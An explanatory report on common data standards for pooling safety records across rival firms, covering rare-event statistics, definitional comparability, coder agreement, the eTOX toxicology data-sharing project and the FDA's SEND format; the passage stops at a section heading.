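# Common data standards for pooling safety data across rival firms

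## What makes two firms' safety records comparable

Pooling safety data means combining records from several firms to count, compare or analyse them together. Several industries have relevant shared formats or categories. Drug makers send animal study results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in one file format, the Standard for Exchange of Nonclinical Data (SEND). Aviation authorities sort accidents into a common list of categories associated with the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. Driverless car operators and AI model developers also produce safety records in the form of crash reports, incident reports and test results.

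Two firms' safety records are comparable when differences between them reflect differences in what happened, not in how each firm recorded it.

### Why firms pool

Serious failures are rare, and one firm may not operate enough to encounter one. Mwendwa (2021), in *Achieving Global Safety Data Aggregation and Processing*, gives the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. The aircraft was new when two of them crashed, in 2018 and 2019, and each country, airline and manufacturer had only a small number of flights in which to notice anything odd. Mwendwa thinks a model built jointly from everyone's flights would likely have found anomalies. Nobody can check that now, but pooling flights does give more chances to observe a rare fault.

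Suppose an AI system fails dangerously in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, where a session is one continuous exchange with a user. If a firm tests 5,000 sessions, the chance that it sees no failures is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. Kaur (2026) gives the same figure for tests of this size in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The firm has a 39% chance of seeing at least one failure. If ten such firms pool their tests, they have 50,000 sessions and a 99% chance of seeing at least one.

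A firm that has recorded no adverse events can still estimate an upper limit for their probability. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons reporting series of operations without complications the rule of three: if an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. This limit is the probability p at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no events in n cases. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.00, and since ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n.

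| | One firm | Ten firms together |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions tested | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Failures to expect at 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Chance of seeing at least one | 39% | 99% |
| Upper bound on the rate if nobody sees any | 6 in 10,000 | 0.6 in 10,000 |

A single firm with a clean record cannot rule out that its system is six times worse than it actually is. Ten firms with clean records could together rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, which would take one firm about 30,000 clean sessions on its own.

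These figures assume that all ten systems fail at the same rate and that the sessions are independent. Test sessions often are not, because, as Kaur points out, test builders write many prompts from a few templates, and a model tends to respond to similar prompts in similar ways. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between responses within a template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 5,000 sessions give about as much information as 2,600 independent ones.

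### What a difference in definition does to the pool

Suppose ten firms run systems that behave identically, but the firms define failure differently. Five count a failure only when it reaches a user, and they find 1 failure per 10,000 sessions. The other five also count near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, such as a dangerous answer that a filter blocked. They find 4 per 10,000.

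The first five firms can expect 2.5 events in their 25,000 sessions, and the five that include near misses can expect 10 in theirs. Together they can expect 12.5 events in 50,000 sessions, or 2.5 in 10,000. That rate is too high for failures that reach users and too low for failures and near misses together, and a larger pool would only estimate it more precisely. The fourfold gap between the two groups comes from the definition alone, but a ranking would put the five firms with fuller records at the bottom. If one more firm starts counting near misses, the pooled rate rises to 2.8 in 10,000 even though no system has changed.

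*Benchmarking the incidence and mortality of severe sepsis in the United States* (2013) compares four published methods of identifying severe sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in the same national sample of hospital records for 2004 to 2009. The narrowest method found an average of 894,013 cases a year and the widest found 3,110,630, or 3.5 times as many. In-hospital mortality was 29.9% under the narrowest method and 14.7% under the widest, so a hospital could appear to halve its mortality by changing its counting method.

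However, the researchers found that cases grew by 13.0% to 13.3% a year whichever method they used. Records with mismatched definitions can still show the same trend, as long as each definition stays fixed.

### The layers of comparability

Case definition is one of seven layers on which two firms' records can differ.

| Layer | What the firms have to share | How two firms can differ |
|---|---|---|
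| Data format | The file layout and fields of a record | One sends a table with a row per event, the other a written narrative |
| Controlled terminology | A fixed list of permitted words or codes | One writes "bird strike", the other "wildlife collision" |
| Case definition | The rule for what counts as an event | One counts near misses, the other only harm |
| Reporting threshold | The rule for which events firms must report, who reports them and how soon | One reports every event within a day, the other only injuries, within a month |
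| Exposure | The measure of activity in which events could have occurred | One divides its count by flights, the other by hours flown |
| Test conditions | The circumstances under which a firm looked for events | One tests an AI model with its safety filters on, the other with them off |
| Coding reliability | The same category for the same event, whoever assigns it | One reviewer files an event under "misuse", another under "malfunction" |

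Differences in format are usually the easiest to fix, but they can make a count wrong if nobody notices them. Cheng, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2024), in *A General Primer for Data Harmonization*, describe their work on eight datasets of government measures against Covid-19. Most had one row per policy, but another had one row per country per day, so a three-day lockdown took up one row in most of the datasets and three in the daily one. Differences in meaning are harder to fix, because two datasets can use the same word for different things. Cheng and colleagues give the example of two disease datasets that both report on "young adults", which means ages 18 to 25 in one and 18 to 30 in the other. A controlled terminology therefore needs a definition for each term, and someone has to read those definitions.

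The definition of a case can greatly change a count, as road deaths show. The international definition includes anyone who dies within thirty days of the crash, but according to SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, until about 2010 Spain and Portugal counted only people who died at the scene. For AI, Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, separate hazards (conditions that could lead to harm) from near misses and from events that did harm, and they found no consensus in July 2025 on what an AI "incident" is. A case definition also has to specify how many times an event counts. If one model makes the same mistake in a thousand deployments, that might be one incident or a thousand, and Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, list this as an open question.

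Reporting thresholds determine which qualifying events reach a shared record and how complete the reports are. Sidhu and colleagues compare deadlines under the European Union's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI models. The AI Act allows 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious incidents, while the California law allows 15 days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A report written after one day will probably contain less information about causes than one written after fifteen. Some events also go unrecorded despite the rules. SWOV estimates that Dutch police fail to register about 15% of road deaths, partly because many people die in crashes that involve only a bicycle, which police do not usually attend.

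Dividing a count of incidents by exposure gives a rate. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". They argue that a raw count of AI incidents mixes three quantities: how readily people report, how widely the system is used, and how often it does harm per unit of use. If a firm's count doubles, any one of these may have doubled. They propose writing the question in a fixed form, "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where the letters stand for the subjects at risk, their opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. If two firms fill in the blanks differently, their rates measure different things and are not directly comparable.

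Safety records that use the same unit of exposure may still not be comparable, because firms or countries may measure that unit differently. SWOV finds that figures for population and numbers of vehicles are fairly easy to compare across European countries. Kilometres travelled would be the more direct measure of exposure, but those figures do not compare well because countries estimate them with different research methods.

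When a firm looks for failures instead of waiting for them, its results depend on the test conditions. Kaur observes that a measured rate of harmful answers depends on the model and also on how testers provoke the answers, how they score them, what kind of attacker they have in mind and how they sample. Changing any of the last four changes the rate even if the model stays the same. The way a firm counts trials can also make its results misleading. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the last reply, has run one trial in Kaur's terms. A firm that logged these as a hundred trials would apply the rule of three and report an upper bound of 3% from a single trial.

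### Measuring whether people code alike

The simplest test of coding reliability is to give two people the same events and see how often they choose the same category. The trouble is that two people who assigned categories at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of events on which the two coders agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

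*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians each judge 20 recordings of fetal heart rate. They agree that 6 are abnormal and 11 are normal, so their observed agreement, pₒ, is 17/20, or 0.85. One calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%, so by chance they would both say "abnormal" in 0.30 × 0.45 of cases and both say "normal" in 0.70 × 0.55. The agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is the sum of these, 0.52. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69.

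The correction matters most when the category of interest is rare, as it tends to be in safety work. Suppose two reviewers read 1,000 reports and each marks 10 as serious, but only two of the reports they mark are the same. They agree on 984 reports, or 98.4%, but 982 of those are reports that neither marked as serious. They would agree on 98.0% by chance alone, so kappa is only 0.19.

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two team members independently code public reports of AI incidents involving children, then checked their agreement on a random 150 of the 1,331 reports. Kappa was 0.58 for whether an incident was a plausible worst case. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the way the system failed. By Krippendorff's convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and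 0.80 supports only tentative ones. The two coders shared a codebook and settled their disagreements by discussion afterwards. Rival firms that each code their own events have no such discussion, so their agreement could easily be lower.

### Agreeing beforehand or translating afterwards

Firms can make their records comparable by agreeing on a standard before they collect data, or by recording events in their own ways and having someone translate the results into one convention later. Cheng and colleagues call the first approach prospective harmonisation and the second retrospective harmonisation, and treat them as ends of a continuum. Using "harmonisation" only for the later translation keeps the two distinct.

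Harmonisation works when the original records hold enough detail. *Harmonization-Information Trade-Offs for Sharing Individual Participant Data in Biomedicine*, a paper on combining data from separate medical studies, says the variables must be "inferentially equivalent", meaning that they convey the same information however they were measured. Suppose that, among the ten firms, those that count near misses also noted whether each event reached a user. An analyst can then drop the near misses and compare all ten firms, keeping all 50,000 sessions and finding a rate of 1 in 10,000. If those firms kept only totals, the analyst has to estimate a conversion factor. Statisticians do this for road deaths. UNDRR's *Road Traffic Accident*, a definition from the UN's disaster-risk office, mentions estimated coefficients for countries that do not apply the thirty-day rule. Dividing by four would work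 for the ten firms only if the ratio of near misses to failures were the same at each of them. Harmonisation also cannot supply near misses that a firm never recorded, so harmonised records tend to be only as detailed as the least detailed originals.

A standard agreed beforehand avoids these losses but has its own drawbacks, several of which Cheng and colleagues list. People with different purposes have to agree on what to measure. An organisation with a long-running dataset will resist changing it, and the convention that wins may reflect the power of its backers more than its scientific merit. The standard does not cover earlier records. Nobody can foresee every later use, so a standard may omit a field that someone needs ten years later. Mwendwa, who favours common standards for aviation data, concedes that reaching formal consensus on them can take a long time.

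The remaining questions for each industry are whether a common standard is necessary for pooling and whether it is sufficient. It is not necessary if firms that kept records in their own ways have still combined them and drawn sound conclusions. It is not sufficient if firms that all follow the standard still produce numbers that cannot be compared fairly, for instance because the standard fixes the file format and vocabulary but each firm chooses its own measure of exposure.

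## Animal toxicity studies and the SEND format

Before testing a new compound in people, a drug maker tests it in animals to learn which organs it harms and at what dose. The results show how far the planned human dose lies below a harmful one. Laboratory staff divide the animals, mostly rats or dogs, into a control group that receives no drug and several groups that each receive a different dose, often for up to four weeks. During that time, staff weigh the animals, record their food intake, appearance and behavior, and test their blood and urine. At the end, they kill the animals, inspect and weigh the organs, and prepare thin slices of tissue for a pathologist to examine under a microscope. *The eTRANSAFE Project on Translational Safety Assessment through Integrative Knowledge Management* (Pognan, Steger-Hartmann and colleagues, 2021) calls this examination, known as histopathology, the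 core of the study report.

Body weights come out in grams at every laboratory. Microscopic findings come out in words, and for decades each laboratory chose its own.

The reports then went into company archives. When 13 drug companies searched theirs for a joint project that began in 2010, most of the studies they found were on paper or in scanned PDF files, as Briggs, Barber and colleagues (2014) report in *Value of shared preclinical safety studies*. Companies rarely published such studies, sometimes because the compound had failed and nobody outside was interested, and sometimes because they were still working on related compounds and did not want to reveal the chemistry to rivals. A few had tried to make their archives searchable, but each effort covered only one firm and often kept the reports' original wording. Terms had changed over the years and differed between companies, and many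 companies used them inconsistently in their own reports.

### Pooling without a prior standard: the eTOX project

The Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership between the European Union and the European drug industry's federation, sponsored the joint project, eTOX, from January 2010 to December 2016. The 13 companies, which included Novartis, Bayer, Pfizer and Roche, worked with 11 academic groups and six small firms. They wanted a database where toxicologists could look up how similar compounds had affected animals, and computer models that would predict toxicity from chemical structure.

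*The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction* (Cases, Briggs and colleagues, 2014) describes how a report got into the eTOX database. The company that owned the report first cleared it for release. Company staff or a contractor then copied the results into agreed fields, and the company checked any contractor's work. The company uploaded the data to Lhasa Limited, a not-for-profit organisation in Leeds, which checked them again against the project's data entry guide.

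For each microscopic finding, the extractors recorded how many animals in each dose and sex group had it, how many the pathologist examined, and how severe it was. For measurements such as blood chemistry, they recorded each group's average, standard deviation and units. If the report included an opinion on whether the drug caused a finding, they copied that too.

They copied the wording of each finding exactly. Any term new to the database then appeared in OntoBrowser, a program Novartis had written, where a curator either matched it to an existing preferred term or created a new one. A second scientist had to approve every match. The database kept both the original wording and the preferred term, so a user could always see what the original pathologist had written. Sanz, Pognan and colleagues report in *Legacy data sharing to improve drug safety assessment* that the curators eventually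 mapped 105,000 original terms to 7,300 preferred ones, or about 14 original terms for each preferred one.

Microscopic findings took the longest to map. By the April 2014 database release, curators had mapped 98% of organ names and 80% of blood chemistry terms, but only 67% of histopathology terms. Briggs and colleagues excluded the unmapped terms when they ranked the most common microscopic findings, so the ranking could have changed as curators mapped more terms.

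Sanz and colleagues name persuading companies to hand over confidential data as the project's first challenge and inconsistent terminology as its second. To address the first, Lhasa acted as an "honest broker", a neutral body that held all the companies' data and controlled who could see what. It signed a separate non-disclosure agreement with each company. Each company decided how sensitive its own data were. It could share a compound's structure and results with the whole project, or share the results but leave the structure with Lhasa, in which case model builders could use the structure only under a secrecy agreement. The share of compounds in the database with confidential structures fell from 37% in August 2014 to about 25% by the end of the project.

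The finished database held 8,196 studies on 1,947 compounds, with nearly nine million data points. About 58% of the studies used rats and 28% used dogs, and 74% lasted 28 days or less. One company found that, for more than 15% of the compounds, other firms had already worked on the same biological target. This overlap helps toxicologists judge whether a new compound's harm comes from its target or from something else in the molecule. If several unrelated molecules aimed at one target all damage the kidney, the target is the likely cause. Companies could also sometimes compare their compound with a competitor's without running another animal study.

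The eTOX project took longer and cost more than planned. IMIM (2010), the Barcelona research institute that helped lead it, announced a five-year effort by 25 organisations with a budget of €13 million. An extension and extra funding made it a seven-year effort by 30 organisations, costing €18.7 million. That is about €2,300 for each study in the database, although the money also paid for software and nearly 200 predictive models. At the end of 2012, three years in, only half of the companies had contributed their first reports. The eTOX Consortium's *IMI1 Final Project Report* (2017) attributes much of the delay to legal clearance and to letting each company classify its own data. The partners also had to redesign the database several times as new kinds of data came in, and they built software to catch extraction errors, which they wished they had looked for earlier.

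So a common standard does not have to come before pooling, but the eTOX companies had some important advantages. Most of their studies followed international test guidelines, so they had similar designs even where the wording differed. The reports gave the number of animals examined, which is needed to calculate rates, and were detailed enough for curators to work out what a pathologist had meant. The curators also took some of their vocabulary from the lists that SEND's developers were drawing up and from INHAND, an international effort by pathologists to agree on names and diagnostic criteria.

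Even with common terms, effects at different doses, in different species or by different routes of administration are not directly comparable, as Cases and colleagues point out, and the project had to write rules for condensing each compound's results into a score. The opinions on whether a drug had caused a finding also came from each company's own scientists, who may have used different thresholds that curators could not correct by standardizing the terms.

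### From an FDA pilot to a published standard

The FDA had started on the other approach, a format agreed in advance, eight years before eTOX began. According to a history in the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials, the agency launched a pilot in 2002 and soon handed the work to the Clinical Data Interchange Standards Consortium (CDISC), a non-profit that also maintains the standard formats for human trials. Companies still sent studies to the FDA on paper, and Lou Ann Kramer of CDISC told the magazine that she used to measure a submission by the number of boxes that went out on a truck.

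CDISC published version 3.0 of its SEND implementation guide in 2011, and the Society of Toxicologic Pathology told its members to expect a requirement in the first half of 2013. But the FDA did not issue its binding guidance until December 2014, and it set the first deadline for two years later, 14 years after the pilot.

### What a SEND submission contains

SEND is a set of tables called domains, each in its own file. CDISC based it on its own model for human trial data. The domains cover most of what a laboratory records, and five of them hold most of the data from an ordinary study.

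| Code | Domain | What one row describes |
|---|---|---|
| DM | Demographics | One animal: its sex, age and group |
| EX | Exposure | A dose or course of dosing: the drug, the amount and the route |
| BW | Body weight | One animal's weight on one day |
| LB | Laboratory tests | One result from one animal's blood or urine sample |
| MI | Microscopic findings | One finding in one tissue of one animal |

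The rows describe individual animals, whereas the eTOX extractors had recorded results for whole groups. Every row from a study has the same study identifier, and rows about an animal also have that animal's identifier, so software can link a rat's liver finding to its dose and blood tests. Other domains describe the study design, deaths, organ weights, and drug concentrations in the blood.

Many fields accept only terms from CDISC's controlled terminology lists. Some lists are closed, and others let a laboratory add a term if none fits. The implementation guides explain which fields each domain needs and how to fill them, with worked examples. The main guide covers general toxicity, cancer studies, and heart and lung safety tests. Separate guides cover reproductive toxicity, genetic toxicity, and studies under the FDA's Animal Rule, which lets the agency approve a drug on animal evidence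 when efficacy trials in people would be unethical or impractical.

Two further files explain the tables. The define file describes every table and field in machine-readable form, including any terms the laboratory has added. The reviewer's guide is a PDF in which the company explains, in prose, anything unusual about the data.

Before submitting a study, a company can use software to check it against CDISC's conformance rules for its guides and the FDA's own rules. The FDA then loads the tables into Janus Nonclinical, a database that lets reviewers draw graphs and build summary tables. For some applications, FDA staff also inspect the files by hand. *CDISC-SEND Common Issues and CDER Policy Updates* (Anderson, Feldmann and colleagues, 2020) reports on 68 studies that staff inspected in 2019. Almost half contained codes or abbreviations where reviewers did not expect them, often undefined.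 In 44% of the studies, the study name in the define file did not follow the FDA's instructions.

### One liver finding as a row of data

Imagine that a pathologist examines a rat from the high-dose group of a four-week study and writes: "Liver: mild, multifocal, acute hepatocellular necrosis." This means that the liver has several small patches where cells have recently died. In the microscopic findings table, the sentence becomes this row:

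| Field | What it holds | Value |
|---|---|---|
| STUDYID | The study | TOX-114 |
| DOMAIN | The table | MI |
| USUBJID | The animal | TOX-114-3012 |
| MISEQ | The row's number for this animal | 7 |
| MITESTCD | The kind of examination | MIEXAM |
| MISPEC | The tissue | LIVER |
| MIORRES | The finding as the pathologist recorded it | Mild, multifocal, acute hepatocellular necrosis |
| MISTRESC | The finding in standard form | NECROSIS |
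| MICHRON | How recent or long-standing it is | ACUTE |
| MIDISTR | How it is spread through the tissue | MULTIFOCAL |
| MISEV | Its severity | MILD |
| MIDTHREL | Whether it contributed to the animal's death | N |

The key step is converting MIORRES to MISTRESC. In its *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide* (2025), the FDA asks companies to reduce a finding like this one to its "base pathological process", which here is necrosis, and to record details such as severity and duration only in their own fields. If three laboratories entered "acute necrosis", "multifocal necrosis" and "hepatocyte necrosis" as the standard finding, a computer would count three findings with one rat each. With the details in separate fields, it counts one finding in three rats, and a reviewer can still pick out the acute cases.

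Because this table has no field for "hepatocellular", the laboratory records it in a supplementary table, SUPPMI, in an entry that refers back to row 7.

Severity is harder to standardise, because laboratories use different scales. SEND's usual scale has five levels, and a laboratory that grades on four cannot always convert its grades without distorting them. For studies that use controlled terminology from before 2018, the FDA therefore allows entries such as "2 OF 4", as long as the company explains them in the define file and the reviewer's guide.

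Healthy tissue also gets a row. If the next rat's liver looks normal, its standard result is UNREMARKABLE, so an analyst can count both the livers the pathologist examined and those with necrosis. Laboratories often need two days to kill and examine all the animals in a group, so the company also records the planned day. If this rat was killed on day 30 instead of day 29, the company enters day 29 as the planned day in the table of animals' deaths, and reviewers can analyse the whole group together.

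A reviewer cannot tell from the row whether the drug caused the necrosis. The eTOX extractors copied the study scientists' opinion on this when a report gave one, but SEND has no place for their conclusions, as Pognan and colleagues note, and it does not include the compound's chemical structure either. They propose an extra domain for the conclusions. A researcher who pools SEND files has more detail about each animal than eTOX offered, but without that domain has to work out which effects the drug caused or go back to the written report.

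### What the FDA requires, and from when

The FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research began requiring SEND in December 2016, and its Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research followed in March 2023. The requirement applies to studies that started after a given date, and the FDA counts a study as started when the study director signs the protocol. In most cases, the drug centre's date for applications to sell a drug is a year earlier than its date for applications to begin commercial human trials.

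| Type of study | Drug centre, applications to sell | Drug centre, applications to begin trials | Biologics centre, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| General toxicity and cancer | 17 December 2016 | 17 December 2017 | 15 March 2023 |
| Heart and lung safety | 15 March 2019 | 15 March 2020 | 15 March 2023 |
| Animal Rule | 15 March 2022 | 15 March 2023 | 15 March 2027 |
| Harm to embryos and fetuses | 15 March 2023 | 15 March 2024 | No date listed |
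| Genetic toxicity in live animals | 15 March 2025 | 15 March 2025 | 15 March 2025 |

Whether a study needs SEND tables depends on when it started, so a company can still submit a rat study begun in 2015 without them. For later studies, it has to include the tables even with a draft report, because the FDA may use the draft to decide whether to allow human trials.

An automated check enforces this when a submission reaches the FDA's electronic gateway. Anderson and colleagues described the check in 2020, before the FDA had switched it on, and the FDA's 2025 guide includes its rules. It covers the sections of an application that hold single-dose, repeat-dose and cancer studies. If a required study arrives without its data, the gateway rejects the submission. To show that a document is exempt, the company includes a very small file, the simplified trial summary, which records the study's start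 date or marks the document as something other than a study, such as a pathologist's written opinion.

The current version of the main guide is 3.1.1. The FDA has required it for studies that started after 15 March 2023, although Certara, a drug-development software and services company, notes that the FDA still accepts version 3.1 and has not set an end date for it. In June 2023 CDISC published the genetic toxicity guide and version 1.2 of the reproductive guide, according to the software company Instem's *New SEND standards from CDISC*, but the FDA's 2025 requirements still list version 1.1 for reproductive studies.

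CDISC is working on a much larger revision, version 4.0. As of January 2025, it aimed to publish in June 2026, according to Certara's *SEND v4.0 What to Expect and When to Expect It*. The FDA reviewed the draft in 2025, according to its *CBER-CDER Data Standards Program 2025 Annual Assessment* (2026). Marc Ellison, a CDISC volunteer, wrote in Instem's *An Easy Guide to Reviewing SEND v4.0* that public review was about to open and would probably happen only once. The FDA will set dates for accepting and then requiring the new version after CDISC publishes the final text, so laboratories will keep using version 3.1.1 for some time.

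Ellison calls it the biggest change in his roughly 15 years with the standard. It adds domains for immune responses, nervous system tests, and skin and eye examinations, which laboratories have had to submit in non-standard ways or only in the written report. Some of the other changes should make pooling easier:

- Laboratories will have to set out in full any scoring scale they use, even if its grades come from the controlled terminology. An analyst could then see what "mild" meant on the scale behind the rat's liver finding.
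- Animals' ages will be numbers instead of text ranges.
- The exposure table will include missed doses as well as the doses that animals received.

The new version will also drop the separate tables for tumours and body weight gain and replace supplementary tables such as SUPPMI with a single new one.

The SEND file type will probably stay the same for now. SEND tables use an old transport format from the statistics program SAS. In 2025 the FDA tested a newer alternative, Dataset-JSON, on five clinical and three animal studies. The agency concluded that the new format was no better than the existing process and that adopting it too early could slow its reviewers.

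### Why rivals adopted one format

Companies had reasons to want a common format before the FDA required one, but each had little reason to go first. A firm that converted its own studies would pay for new software and staff training, while most of the benefit would come from comparing its studies with those of other firms, which it could not do until they had converted theirs.

The timing fits this explanation. The 3.0 guide was available from 2011, but Applied Clinical Trials dates the first SEND-compliant studies to 2016, the year of the first deadline. The FDA received 25 applications with SEND data in 2017, 173 in 2018 and 539 in 2019. *sendigR* (Snyder, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports that the drug centre had more than 10,000 SEND datasets by 2024. The effect of the requirement can't be separated from that of better software in these numbers, but the steepest growth came as the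 rule for human trial applications began to apply.

The FDA could get rival firms to adopt SEND because any company that wants to sell a drug in the United States needs its approval. Section 745A(a) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows the agency to specify an electronic format for applications, and the 2014 guidance used that power. The requirement applied to all applicants from the same date, so bearing the cost put no company at a disadvantage. The FDA also gave ample notice. In 2020 it said its practice was to require a new standard only for studies that start at least 24 months after it announces support for it.

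Contract laboratories probably helped too. They ran 116 of the 124 studies that FDA staff examined in detail between 2017 and 2019, and drug companies ran the other eight. A laboratory with dozens of clients has a good reason to set up SEND once and use it for all of them.

Cases and colleagues mention that eTOX members sat on the teams that worked on SEND and INHAND, so some of the people translating old reports also helped to write the standard for new ones. But the companies lacked a reason to all start using it at the same time.

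The law and the 2014 guidance make the SEND format compulsory, but much of the FDA's advice on filling in individual fields, including how to reduce a finding to its base process, is in a guide that the agency labels non-binding. A company can therefore pass the gateway and still describe a finding differently from its competitors.

The rule also did not require companies to share anything with each other. They send their SEND files to the FDA in confidence, and Snyder and colleagues could not release the submitted data they analyzed. FDA scientists can search thousands of studies from rival firms in one format, but each firm can search only its own studies and any that its competitors agree to share.

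## Comparing drug companies' studies after SEND

FDA toxicologists often need to compare drugs from rival companies. Page's *BioCelerate Assessment of SEND-Enabled Cross-Study Analysis* (2019), a set of slides from a June workshop, gives some of their examples. After several drugs of one class caused the same serious harm in human trials, FDA staff searched more than 100 applications for a change in animals' blood that could have predicted it. In another class, some animals developed skin damage so severe that they lost a limb, and staff checked more than ten applications to see whether it happened in only one species. For a general profile of a drug class, they look through the study reports and earlier reviews of every application in it.

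If SEND files were consistent, a script could do much of this searching. To find out how consistent they were, the FDA worked with BioCelerate, a non-profit through which drug companies cooperate on preclinical research.

### One question, 1,800 studies

The partners began with control animals. Untreated animals also develop lesions, so a toxicologist who finds dead liver tissue in a treated rat wants to know how often it occurs in untreated rats of the same strain and age. A single study has too few controls to measure that rate.

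Carfagna, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging the Value of CDISC SEND Data Sets for Cross-Study Analysis*, tested a typical question about past control animals on the more than 1,800 SEND studies that the FDA then held. They split the question into the pieces of information it required and found that companies had supplied them at rates ranging from 6% to 99%. For fields that were filled in less than 90% of the time or had no controlled terminology, they tried writing scripts to extract the information. The scripts worked for the phase of the study, the identification of control animals and the microscopic findings, but not reliably for the names of the vehicle, the animal supplier and the test facility.

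The vehicle, the liquid or other substance that carries the drug, can have effects of its own, and control animals usually receive it alone. *Analysis of rat toxicology studies* (Duchateau-Nguyen, Piraino and colleagues, 2026) mentions a study at the Swiss drug company Roche in which an oil used as the vehicle raised cholesterol and lowered blood protein. Of the 1,163 rat studies in Roche's archive, only 189 (16%) name the vehicle in the summary table, and they describe it in 119 different ways. SEND has a field for the vehicle but no standard way to describe its composition, so even a single company's entries don't match.

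FDA staff have also looked at how much SEND files differ when the studies are alike. Anderson, Feldman and Dharmaraj (2023), in *Common Issues with SEND Data Submitted for Safety Pharmacology Studies*, reviewed 24 studies of drugs' effects on dogs' hearts, each from a different laboratory company. In this kind of study, each dog receives every dose in turn, usually with a break in between. For the measurements that the companies had submitted, the reviewers found no missing records and no conflicts with the written reports. The laboratories had organised the same information differently, however:

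- Seventeen laboratories entered the dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and seven entered the total milligrams that the dog received.
- Thirteen of 21 laboratories recorded the breaks between doses as separate periods. The other eight recorded one treatment straight after another, although all but one of their written reports mentioned a break.
- For a measurement taken over an interval, such as one to two hours after dosing, some laboratories used the start as the time label and others the end. The SEND guide allows either, or a point somewhere in the middle.

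Two studies could therefore show the same fall in blood pressure an hour apart even if it happened at the same time in both. A reviewer with one study can usually resolve this by reading the report, but a script that processes hundreds of studies needs a rule for every variant.

Some of the differences were mistakes. One laboratory entered the actual end of each measurement interval instead of the planned end. The actual times varied from dog to dog, so the FDA's software could not average the dogs' results. In a separate analysis of 79 studies, the FDA found that some laboratories had reported a result as text without the number to use in calculations.

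### Merging synonyms can reverse a ranking

The partnership also produced sendigR, a program by Snyder and colleagues that loads SEND files into a database and selects control animals by species, strain, sex, age, route of dosing and study date. It comes with a second program, xptcleaner, which replaces variant terms with preferred ones using a list of synonyms that the user supplies. The list is needed because laboratories apply the standard differently, use different versions of it and add their own terms where it allows this.

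Snyder and colleagues tried xptcleaner on two years of data from 873 control animals. They counted findings of "cellularity, increased", which means a tissue has more cells than normal.

| | Lung | Spleen |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with the finding, before merging terms | 6 (0.69%) | 21 (2.41%) |
| Animals with the finding, after merging terms | 56 (6.41%) | 24 (2.75%) |

Before the merger, the finding looked more than three times as common in the spleen as in the lung, but afterwards it was more than twice as common in the lung as in the spleen.

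Snyder and colleagues rightly present this as a case for cleaning data before using them, but the merger did more than correct errors. It included "alveolar macrophages, increased", which refers to immune cells in the lung's air sacs. That is a preferred term in CDISC's list, so a laboratory that used it had followed the standard. Snyder and colleagues merged it because they wanted to count increases in any type of cell. A toxicologist interested in macrophages would keep it separate and get a different ranking from the same files. The merger also included "aggregate" and "follicles, increased", which another analyst might have left out.

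The controlled terminology standardized the names of findings, but each analyst still has to choose a case definition that determines which findings to count. Two companies with different synonym lists could calculate different background rates from identical data.

### One damaged liver among ten rats

Snyder and colleagues also show how a toxicologist might use a background rate to help judge whether a drug caused liver necrosis. In their hypothetical one-month study of four groups of ten male rats, one rat in the high-dose group has necrosis and no rat in the other groups does.

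They searched the FDA's data for control rats of the right age. Among male rats 60 to 120 days old, which covers nearly all rats at the end of a one-month study, 2% had liver necrosis. Among those 220 to 280 days old, the usual age at the end of a six-month study, about 8% did. They conclude that the drug probably caused the necrosis in the one-month study, because the pattern would be unlikely by chance. If the same result came from a six-month study, they conclude, nobody could be reasonably certain that the drug was the cause.

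If each rat has a probability p of developing necrosis without the drug, the chance of at least one case among ten rats is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

| Chance of necrosis in a group of ten, with no drug effect | Younger rats (2%) | Older rats (8%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one rat | 18% | 57% |
| At least two rats | 1.6% | 19% |

The background rate matters, but 18% is not a low probability. Toxicologists usually require a probability below 5% to call a difference statistically significant. At 18%, nearly one in five harmless drugs would produce at least one case in the high-dose group, and pathologists examine many other tissues where a lesion could also appear by chance. The absence of necrosis in the other groups adds little evidence against the drug, because if chance alone gives one of the forty rats necrosis, there is a one in four probability that this rat is in the high-dose group.

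Two or more cases in the high-dose group would be surprising in young rats, where the probability is 1.6%, but not in old rats, where it is 19%. A single case in young rats doesn't settle the cause, but it is a reason to check the other liver results, such as blood enzyme levels.

The 2% is also an average over many laboratories. If the true rate at the laboratory that ran the study were 5%, the chance of at least one case would be 40%. To check this, the toxicologist would need data on control rats from that laboratory, but the test facility's name is one of the three items that Carfagna and colleagues could not reliably extract.

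### What rivals will share with each other

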